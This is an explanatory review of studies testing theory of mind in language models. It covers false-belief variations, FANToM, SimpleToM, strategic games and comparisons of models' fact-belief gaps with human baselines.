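Kosinski suggested that Davinci may have failed the stories with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency, not because it lacked theory of mind. He compared this to an intelligence test that disadvantages poor children by asking about a regatta.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this kind of explanation using 14 stories about transparent containers with false labels. In one, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues added one missing inference at a time and asked each question 20 times.

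| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" only | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | – | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

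Explaining transparency made no difference, so misunderstanding the word is unlikely to be the main problem for these two models. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that she recognised the contents. Sentences of similar length about the label or visualising the contents helped much less.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite this study as evidence that many of the errors come from limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. The results only partly support that. GPT-4 missed the inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will know what is in it, and Pi and colleagues consider this inference arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. GPT-4 could use a statement about what Anna knew, but it often failed to work out what she knew from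 what she could see.

This also explains how GPT-4 could do well on Kosinski's controls but badly on Ullman's changes. Kosinski's controls spell out how Sam learns the truth. She opens the bag and looks inside, or her cousin tells her what it contains. In Ullman's transparent-bag version, the model has to infer that she has noticed the contents.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, because the added sentences raised its score without making the stories more like the standard version. This evidence is limited because the most helpful sentence says that Anna recognises the contents, which leaves the model little to work out about her belief.

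### The same changes in newer models

Ullman expected later models to pass his stories. He declined to publish a program for generating more of them because developers could train a model on every variation without improving its reasoning about minds. He later co-wrote *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, which accepts that models can succeed on tests designed for people.

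Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They used seven of his eight changes and wrote two stories for each. They scored the explanation as well as the answer, and gave half marks when a model corrected itself. The table groups their results, in per cent.

| Model | Four changes to the label story (8 stories) | Character told of the move (2 stories) | Transparent containers, or "on" instead of "in" (4 stories) |
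|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 100 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 88 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 81 | 100 | 25 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 69 | 75 | 0 |

Newer models solved most of the altered stories that GPT-3.5 had failed, and Claude did better when it reasoned before answering. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report that GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a false-belief story in which the containers change places. GPT-4o sometimes named the container that had moved into the correct one's original position.

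However, the two changes on which GPT-4 scored zero in 2023 were still almost unsolved in the study by de Haan and colleagues. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Claude's summary of its reasoning listed the events correctly, classified the story as a classic false-belief task, and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The summary did not mention that Adu would see the flower on entering the room.

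De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because solving these stories requires picturing the scene. But the same models did well when the container with the false label was transparent, which also requires working out what someone can see. They may instead fail because these stories keep the whole Sally-Anne plot, in which a character leaves, someone moves an object, and the character returns. With only four such stories and no human scores, the study can't show whether the familiar plot is the cause or whether people would also find these stories confusing.

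## How to check that answers agree across question types

Researchers can test whether a model's answers agree by asking about the same piece of knowledge in several ways without changing the story. For example, someone who knows that Sally was out of the room when Anne moved the marble can say where Sally will look, list the people who know where the marble is, and decide whether Sally needs to be told. If a model answers one of these questions correctly and another wrongly, its correct answer may depend more on the form of the question than on any grasp of what Sally knows.

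### Six questions about one conversation

*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answers agree across question types, using 256 conversations in which people make small talk, leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns.

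The fact question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The researchers turned it into six questions about what people know:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words) | She does not know |
| The same question, with two options | "Kailey does not know the breed", not "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" |
| Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? (a list) | Linda, David, Sally |
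| Does David know the correct answer? (yes or no, for each person) | Yes for everyone except Kailey |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? (a list) | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does Sally know this? (yes or no, for each person) | Yes for everyone except Kailey |

All six depend on who was present when the others discussed the breed. Asking who knows the answer is slightly harder than asking who knows that Linda has a golden retriever, because the model must first find the answer.

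The design follows two rules that the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020. One requires the character's state of mind to differ from the answerer's, since otherwise the answerer could report their own. Dennett made much the same point about chimpanzees. A model has no beliefs of its own about the dog, but it reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, so the researchers treat it as an observer who knows everything.

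The other rule is that a model should not be able to reach the right answer by a simpler process. Kim and colleagues therefore made the wrong answers to belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones. A model that matches words will choose the wrong answer, the golden retriever. A model that always replies "she doesn't know" could do well on many belief questions, but it would fail the list questions, which require it to name the people who do know.

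InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3.5, wrote the conversations, and GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers. Paid workers then checked them, and the researchers removed about 8.6% of the question sets as faulty.

### What models scored in 2023

The table shows some results for models that read only the part of the conversation around the person's absence. The last column is a form of joint accuracy, the share of question sets in which a model got every question right, leaving out the belief question that models answered in their own words.

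| | Facts | Belief, two options | Listing who knows the answer | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 60.9 | 17.7 | 56.3 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 59.8 | 53.5 | 40.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4, March version | 77.6 | 39.0 | 34.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, June version | 62.9 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 12.3 |
| People | – | 93.8 | 90.6 | 87.5 |

The fact scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the official one, so they can't be compared directly with the belief scores. But doing well on facts did not guarantee doing well on beliefs. The March version of GPT-4 had the best fact score but picked the right belief only 39% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT picked the wrong belief more than 80% of the time, answering as if the absent person knew what they had missed.

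GPT-4's June version scored 73.3% on two-option questions and 37.8% on list questions. Part of this difference is luck, since a guesser will get half of the two-option questions right but very few of the list questions. The usual correction for guessing lowers the two-option score to about 47%, which is much closer to the list score.

A model can get a low joint score in the last column because it is bad at one type of question. A low score is therefore not necessarily a sign of what Kim and colleagues call "illusory" theory of mind, where a model answers one question correctly but fails another that needs the same reasoning. GPT-4 correctly answered both the list and the yes/no questions about who knew the answer in only 28.6% of sets, so its joint score could not have been higher than that, however consistent it was otherwise.

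A more direct measure is how often a model's answers about the same person agree. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave consistent answers about who knew what for 66.8% of characters, and ChatGPT did so for 51.6%.

Training on other FANToM conversations did not fully solve the problem for the smaller Flan-T5-XL. The model then matched people's score of 93.4% on two-option belief questions, but it answered every question correctly in only 53.7% of sets.

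### The 2026 rerun

In June 2026, a writer on an online forum gave 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets to newer models. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in 67.4% of the sets, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 scored 12.3% when answering directly and 26.6% when prompted to think step by step. The higher score is a fairer baseline if the newer models reasoned before answering. The improvement is large from either baseline.

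The newer models still did better on two-option belief questions than on listing who knew something. They sometimes treated people as knowing information they had missed. In one conversation, Nathaniel joins after Josue describes how volunteering in Ecuador changed his priorities, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. The models also made the opposite mistake, leaving people off a list because nothing those people said confirmed that they had taken in the information. In 2023, by contrast, wrong lists more often included people who had missed the information than left out people who had heard it.

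Some of FANToM's official answers are disputable. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the official answer, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he thinks she does know about it, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as good, and it requires more attention to Collin's state of mind.

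One person did the rerun, using only a fifth of the test. With 174 sets, chance could move a score by about seven points either way. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, marked the answers, whereas the original study used fixed rules, so the change in marking may account for some of the improvement.

The human figure is even less certain. Eleven computer science students answered 32 question sets between them and got 28 completely right. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also didn't have to answer the yes/no questions, because the researchers considered them redundant after the lists. Models had to answer them and could lose a set by contradicting their own lists. People are probably still ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test, but 20 points may overstate the difference.

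### Does reasoning make the answers agree?

Asking a model to think step by step can raise its scores without making it more consistent. The table gives the 2023 results with and without this instruction. "Consistent" is the share of characters for whom a model's answers agreed with each other.

| Model | Everything right, direct | Everything right, step by step | Consistent, direct | Consistent, step by step |
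|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June version | 12.3 | 26.6 | 66.8 | 73.4 |
| InstructGPT | 0.4 | 6.2 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| ChatGPT | 0.1 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 43.3 | 24.3 |

GPT-4 improved on both measures, but ChatGPT and Llama-2 became less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning mostly helped models identify who did *not* know something. When listing who knew, most models less often included someone who had been absent, but more often left out someone who had been there. On ParaphrasedToMi, more reasoning similarly raised o3-mini's score on false beliefs and lowered its score on true ones.

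De Haan and colleagues compared published scores on several tests and found that models trained to reason had their largest advantage over most other models on FANToM. They suggest this is because FANToM gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly, which penalizes inconsistency. They conclude that these models find the right answer more consistently but have not acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds.

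One of the paper's own examples supports this reading. Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning turned off, Claude said Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys there. The model could evidently reach the right answer but did not do so reliably.

Reasoning models still made many errors in 2025. In Kim and colleagues' study of ParaphrasedToMi, DeepSeek R1 scored between 38% and 62% on FANToM's three main question types.

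### From what Mary knows to what she will do

FANToM's questions all ask, in one form or another, what somebody knows or believes. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models use this knowledge when the question doesn't mention it. Their 1,147 stories are only two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

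- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that people don't see what is inside a closed can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand sales, health care and locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human judges approved.

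The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50% in each column.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
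| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the character was unaware, but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only half the time. In at least 46% of the stories, it must therefore have answered that the character was unaware of something and also predicted that they would act on it, as if Mary would report mould she didn't know about. GPT-5 was about 15 percentage points better than GPT-4o at predicting behaviour, but no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

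"What does Sally think?" and "Where will Sally look?" are both belief questions on the Sally-Anne test, because answering either requires knowing what Sally believes. SimpleToM suggests that models can do much worse on the second kind, so the size of a fact-belief gap may depend on which kind researchers ask.

Gu and colleagues call the ability to say what someone knows "explicit" theory of mind, and the ability to use that information "applied" theory of mind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people with certain clinical profiles can correctly say what others believe but fail to use this to predict what those others will do. The same pattern in a model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its correct answers about awareness are fake.

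A weakness of SimpleToM is that the character is unaware in every story, so the right answer is always "no" to the awareness question and "yes" to the judgement question. A model that tends to answer "no" would do very well on awareness and very badly on judgement, as GPT-4o and Llama did. True-belief versions, in which Mary has already opened the can, would show how much of the gap comes from this tendency.

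A tendency to say "no" can't explain the behaviour scores, because the behaviour question offers a choice between two actions. But a story that starts with mouldy chips may lead a model to predict that someone will find the mould, since writers seldom mention mould for no reason. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whether or not the buyer knows about the mould. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three types of question more consistently than models do, which suggests that these ambiguities don't fully explain the models' inconsistency.

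Results also varied with the kind of situation. In stories about health care products, models predicted a character's behaviour almost as well as the character's awareness. Gu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more careful with medical topics. If so, models may have done well on these stories because they were cautious about medicine, not because they reasoned better about the character.

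### What a reminder repaired

Gu and colleagues tried three ways to get models to use information they already had. They told the models in general terms to consider everyone's state of mind, asked them to think step by step, or put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt.

| Model | Behaviour: no help | Step by step | Reminder | Judgement: no help | Step by step | Reminder |
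|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

The general instruction raised behaviour scores by at most about six points, while the reminder raised them by around 30. The reminder only repeated the models' own answer, so it gave them no information they couldn't already produce. They had apparently failed to recall the character's ignorance when answering the behaviour questions.

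Step-by-step reasoning was less effective because a model's reasoning could be long and still leave out what the character knew. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o listed these facts correctly, then wrote that offering to carry the box would put the neighbour at risk of a bite. It predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, even though the neighbour did not know about the snake.

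Even with the reminder, GPT-4o and Llama got most of the judgement questions wrong. Claude's much higher score shows that a model can answer them when reminded of what the character doesn't know. The other two may have taken "reasonable" to mean sensible in light of all the facts.

### Predicting an opponent and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) argue that most tests of theory of mind for language models are broken because they measure only predictions. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to them. We usually assume that a person who can predict what others will do will also adapt to them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the lack of this connection in models a "knowing-doing gap".

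The simplest experiment had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is always paper. The researchers measured how well a model adapted by its average regret, the number of points per round that it lost by not playing the best response:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right).$$

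Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, and *r*ₜ* is the reward for the best response. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A perfect player has a regret of 0, and one that picks moves at random has a regret of about 1.

The researchers also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best response to its own prediction. The counting program in the last row is a simple learner that tallies the opponent's moves and tries out its own.

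| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 predicted its opponent's next move almost perfectly but then played little better than at random. An even mix of moves is safest against an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one that has played rock 50 times in a row.

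Even when the prompt told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to do, the model still had a regret of 0.24, about three times that of the counting program, so missing predictions can't be the reason. Riemer and colleagues think part of the difficulty is reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

DeepSeek's small reasoning model showed the reverse pattern, responding almost perfectly but doing much worse at saying what the opponent would do. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to previous moves. A model can therefore predict well without adapting well, and vice versa.

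These games provide more evidence about consistency than about beliefs. The counting program adapts very well, yet nobody would say it attributes beliefs to its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what it achieves, not how it works. A game can test whether a model attributes beliefs only if success depends on what another player believes.

### Acting on what a teammate believes

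*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game of this kind. The model teams up with B against C and D. Players enter and leave a room, and put objects into containers or move them. At the end, the model learns which player must name what a certain container holds. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

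Suppose B sees a ball put into a box and then leaves. C moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. If B will have to say what is in the box, the model should tell B about the banana. If the ball is still in the box, or was taken out and put back, B is already right and the model should pass, meaning say nothing. False-belief and true-belief scenes are equally common, so a model that always tells B would score 50%.

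Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. The people did well throughout. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they acted without reasoning first. On the choice between true and false beliefs, seven of the more capable models averaged 64.3%, but GPT-5.2-chat raised that average by scoring 98.3%. The other six scored between 53% and 63%.

Six of the seven also answered the ordinary question, "What does B believe the box contains?" They were right 99.7% of the time. The two figures come from different mixes of scenes, so the large difference between them may not reflect a gap between knowing and acting. Ackerman scored the ordinary question only on false beliefs, while the models' typical mistake in the game was to tell B something that B already correctly believed. A model that assumed B was always wrong would pass the ordinary question and make this same mistake. Asking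 the ordinary question about the true-belief scenes would help show whether the models misjudged B's belief or judged it correctly and told B anyway.

Another control makes it unlikely that the models misunderstood the game. When Ackerman replaced the scene with a list of what each player knew or believed, the seven capable models' average rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. They could choose the right action when the beliefs were written out for them. With the same list, the seven weakest models' average rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. Ackerman infers that the capable models have trouble tracking beliefs in a form they can use to choose an action.

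Reasoning before acting largely closed the gap, and the best models then played almost perfectly. They often began by writing out what each player knew, which is much the same as producing the list themselves. SimpleToM's reminder seems to have worked similarly.

The hardest task for the models was recognising when their own character didn't know what was in the box. If the character leaves while others stay in the room, someone may have changed the contents, so the model should ask its teammate. No model did notably better than chance without reasoning, though some recent models matched people when they used it.

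### Coordinating with a partner and creating beliefs

A model may also need to keep its own knowledge separate from a partner's. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which two models must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker and the other a chemist, and the list is "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "mixture" is a natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows both professions, the baker should choose "molecule", since the chemist has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows the other's profession, the intended answer is "house", the common word connected with neither profession.

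Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. It struggled in the third, where neither player knew the other's profession, unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew. Without such a prompt, most of the 14 models failed almost every time in the third situation, usually because at least one player chose the word that suited its own profession. Rocca and colleagues trace many failures to models confusing their own knowledge with their partner's, much as models answered as if Kailey knew the dog's breed. However, the third situation is the least clear because the players don't know how the researchers chose the words, so "house" is not an obvious choice even for someone who reasons carefully about their partner.

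Acting isn't always harder for models than answering questions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) told models which beliefs characters should end up with, and the models had to produce those beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, a model would have to get her out of the room before moving the marble. The researchers also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which a ready-made story produced the same beliefs.

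For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it had to answer questions. With the same drop in odds, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass about 53% of the action versions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions. It completed about 80% of all the action tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people.

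The comparison with people is only approximate, because people used a click-and-drag display and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks. GPT-5 was more sensitive than people to the setting of a task, such as a hotel or a military base, although the setting was irrelevant to the solution.

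## How to compare models with people on both kinds of question

A gap between fact and belief questions is evidence against theory of mind only if people, who have theory of mind, don't show a similar gap, and some do. In the 1985 Sally-Anne study, every preschooler answered the fact questions correctly, but 15% failed the belief question at least once in two trials. Adults find that story easy, but on harder stories they also make more mistakes about characters' minds than about events.

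Most of the studies described so far can't show how a model's gap compares with people's. ToMi came without human scores, and the students who answered FANToM's belief questions have no score for its fact questions. A fair comparison subtracts the human gap from the model's:

$$\text{excess gap} = (F_{\text{model}} - B_{\text{model}}) - (F_{\text{people}} - B_{\text{people}})$$

Here *F* is accuracy on fact questions and *B* is accuracy on belief questions. A positive result means that the model has more trouble with beliefs, relative to facts, than people do. The model and the people must answer the same questions, and the model must be able to answer the fact questions.

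### Facts and mental states of matched complexity

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, first released in 2024. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words each on everyday social situations, such as competition at work or marital infidelity. Each story has 20 true-or-false statements, ten about what characters think, want or feel and ten about facts.

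The mental-state statements involve two to six nested mental states. Each of these levels, or "orders", also has fact statements containing the same number of simple claims. Street and colleagues count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their order 2 matches the Sally-Anne question, usually called first-order belief, and their order 3 is what others call second-order.

Each of 29,259 adults in the UK read one story twice and judged a single statement, so nobody could learn from earlier questions. The researchers gave the same statements to five models and compared the models' probabilities for "true" and "false". The table shows accuracy in per cent, with gaps calculated from the raw counts.

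| | Facts | Mental states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 90.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 88.6 | 5.7 |
| Flan-PaLM | 93.6 | 84.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 52.5 | 10.4 |
| PaLM | 59.6 | 59.3 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4's gap was slightly smaller than people's, while Google's Flan-PaLM had a gap about two points larger. People had the highest ratio of mental-state mistakes to factual mistakes. They made nearly four times as many mistakes on mental-state statements as on factual ones, while GPT-4 made twice as many.

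The models at the bottom of the table show why a small gap is not a sign of ability. LaMDA had no gap because it answered "true" to everything. PaLM did little better than chance on either kind of statement. Instruction tuning, which turned PaLM into Flan-PaLM, raised its fact score by 34 points and its mental-state score by 25, so the gap widened even though the model got much better at both. GPT-3.5's gap is also hard to interpret, since its mental-state score was no better than chance and it chose "true" about half as often when the question mentioned "false" first.

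Forgetting doesn't explain the human gap. In the 2024 version by Street and colleagues, people scored 95.7% on facts and 88.6% on mental states when the story had disappeared from the screen. When they could still see it, they scored 99.3% and 92.1%, so the gap was about seven points either way. Ambiguous wording probably doesn't explain most of the gap either. In a pilot with 1,440 people, the researchers looked for statements that many people got wrong, found 15 cases of ambiguity and corrected them.

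Street and colleagues suggest that models do better on fact questions because the answers are in the text, while questions about minds also require an inference from general knowledge of how people behave. Human readers need to make that inference too.

### How precise the comparison is

These are the mental-state scores by order, in per cent:

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
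|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 54 |
| 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 52 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 59 | 57 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 59 |
| 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 | 57 | 41 |

Street and colleagues give fact scores only as totals, so their tables don't show whether longer fact statements were harder too. They conclude that GPT-4 did better than adults at order 6, but the difference was not significant in their own statistical test. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people was at order 5, where people did better.

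Each order has only 14 statements, tested under four slightly different conditions, so GPT-4's lead at order 6 amounts to one or two statements. A few difficult statements may also explain the odd rise in people's scores from 82% at order 4 to 98% at order 5, although Street and colleagues suggest that a new mental process might begin to help at order 5. Over the whole test, the gap is about five statements for people and about four for GPT-4. These are too close to say whose gap is larger, but GPT-4's is clearly far smaller than GPT-3's gap of 30 points or more on ToMi.

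The human scores also come from the majority answer of about 50 people for each statement under each condition, so they don't describe a typical person. If each person had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have done better than most individual adults, whose own fact-belief gap could be larger or smaller than seven points.

### Children on a similar test

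Max van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with 73 children in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023). Thirty-six children aged nine or ten took a test with two stories, ten questions about characters' minds and twelve memory questions of matching complexity. In one story, Sam asks Helen where to buy stamps, and she sends him to the wrong place. One question about minds is whether Helen thought that Sam did not believe she knew where the shop was. The matching memory question combines three things that happened in the story.

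The children scored over 85% on memory questions at every level except the fourth, where one confusing question brought the average down. On questions about minds, their accuracy fell by about 22 points from the first level to the second and stayed low. They could reread the text and had drawings to help them, so memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Almost all the models did worse than the children on both kinds of question. The exception was GPT-4, which did better than the children on questions about minds beyond the second level.

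The younger group's scores show how much a human baseline depends on the test's format. Thirty-seven children aged seven or eight read a Sally-Anne story on a screen, typed their answers and explained them. They averaged 45% of the available points on the first-order story and 22.5% on the second-order one, although most younger children can pass a first-order test when an experimenter acts it out. Several models scored higher, but this is weak evidence that they understood false beliefs better than the children did, because the task also tested reading, typing and explaining.

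GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost even this advantage when van Duijn and colleagues kept the type of false belief in the second-order stories but changed the whole scenario. Both models then scored well below the children.

### People and models who follow the plot equally well

Gaps are easier to compare when people and a model score the same on fact questions. Jones, Trott and Bergen made such a comparison in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024), for one of the six EPITOME tasks. Their main model was a version of GPT-3 not trained with rewards for preferred answers.

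In this task, 227 people read Ernest Hemingway's short story *The End of Something*, about a couple who break up, and answered questions in their own words. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| | Comprehension | Characters' mental states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 83 | 46 | 37 |
| People with perfect comprehension | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 62 | 38 |

GPT-3 had a gap of 38 points, and the 55 people who understood the plot equally well had a gap of 43. So a large gap was normal for people on these questions. But there were only five questions about the plot and eight about mental states, and Hemingway leaves his characters' feelings for the reader to infer. GPT-3 may also have had an unfair advantage from being trained on the story and on essays about it, whereas Jones and colleagues excluded people who had read the story before.

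Another of the six tasks did reveal a gap that people didn't have. It used stories with up to seven levels of nested mental states, such as what Anne knows Bob believes about Charlie. The control questions were also nested, but about other relationships, for example "Stephen has Biology with Megan's sister Lauren". They are a stricter match than a list of separate facts because the reader has to follow the same kind of sentence structure. People stayed accurate on both kinds of question at all seven levels. GPT-3 was no better than chance on mental states beyond level five but had no such drop on the control questions, so difficulty with long, nested sentences can't explain its failure.

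The false-belief task in EPITOME shows how the choice of participants can create a gap between people's scores on fact and belief questions. Jones and colleagues used data from 1,156 people, but excluded 513 because they couldn't correctly name both the object's first and final location. The remaining people had therefore all answered both fact questions correctly, and they completed a sentence about the character's belief correctly 83% of the time, a gap of 17 points. GPT-3 scored 74% on the same sentences. Including the excluded people would have sharply lowered the human fact score and might have removed the gap. Many of them may not have been paying attention.

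There is no single human gap to subtract from a model's, because its size depends on the questions, the format and who counts as a participant. This makes a model's gap easier to excuse on difficult stories than on simple ones. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, people were nearly perfect on ordinary stories about a moved object, which leaves almost no room for a gap. Attentive adults are therefore unlikely to show the gaps of 29 to 42 points that models had on ToMi in 2025, although those figures also include second-order questions.

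### Results across several tests

Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five tests. About 50 people took each test, and each model took it 15 times. The table compares the models' scores with people's.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | equal | equal | equal |
| Irony | higher | lower | lower |
| Hints | higher | equal | lower |
| Lies, sarcasm and other non-literal remarks | higher | equal | lower |
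| Tactless remarks | lower | lower | higher |

The last row is surprising, because Llama 2 was the weakest model on most of the other tests. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa calls them horrible. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. In this test, the correct answer is always no. The GPT models usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, and only two of their 349 answers were yes.

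When the researchers asked which was *more likely*, GPT-4 got every question right. They infer that it had worked out what Lisa probably knew but was too cautious to commit to an answer. A model that always assumes ignorance would also pass, so they wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker seemed not to know, seemed to know, or gave no clue either way. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as did those of 900 people. Llama 2 did not distinguish speakers who seemed to know from those who gave no clue, so its perfect score probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

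GPT-4 still differed from people when there was no clue, with 42 of its 90 answers expressing uncertainty, compared with 28 of 303 from people. It is debatable whether this counts as worse social reasoning, because the story didn't provide the answer.

Results also depend on which tests researchers choose. Keller and Eisenmann describe another comparison in which GPT-4 scored about ten points below people on every task.

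### Playing against an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 language model runs in two games. "Mentalization" here means inferring what others believe and intend, and using this to choose one's own actions.

In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that reacts to the player's earlier choices and takes into account what the player expects it to do. The table shows average earnings per round over 150 rounds. People earned about 27.

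| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict the employer's move first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people without being told to make predictions. The other models improved a lot when asked for a prediction, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were at chance, and Gemini's were worse. The models may have improved partly because they varied their moves more. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which an employer can easily exploit. A higher score in this game therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model better understands what its opponent is thinking.

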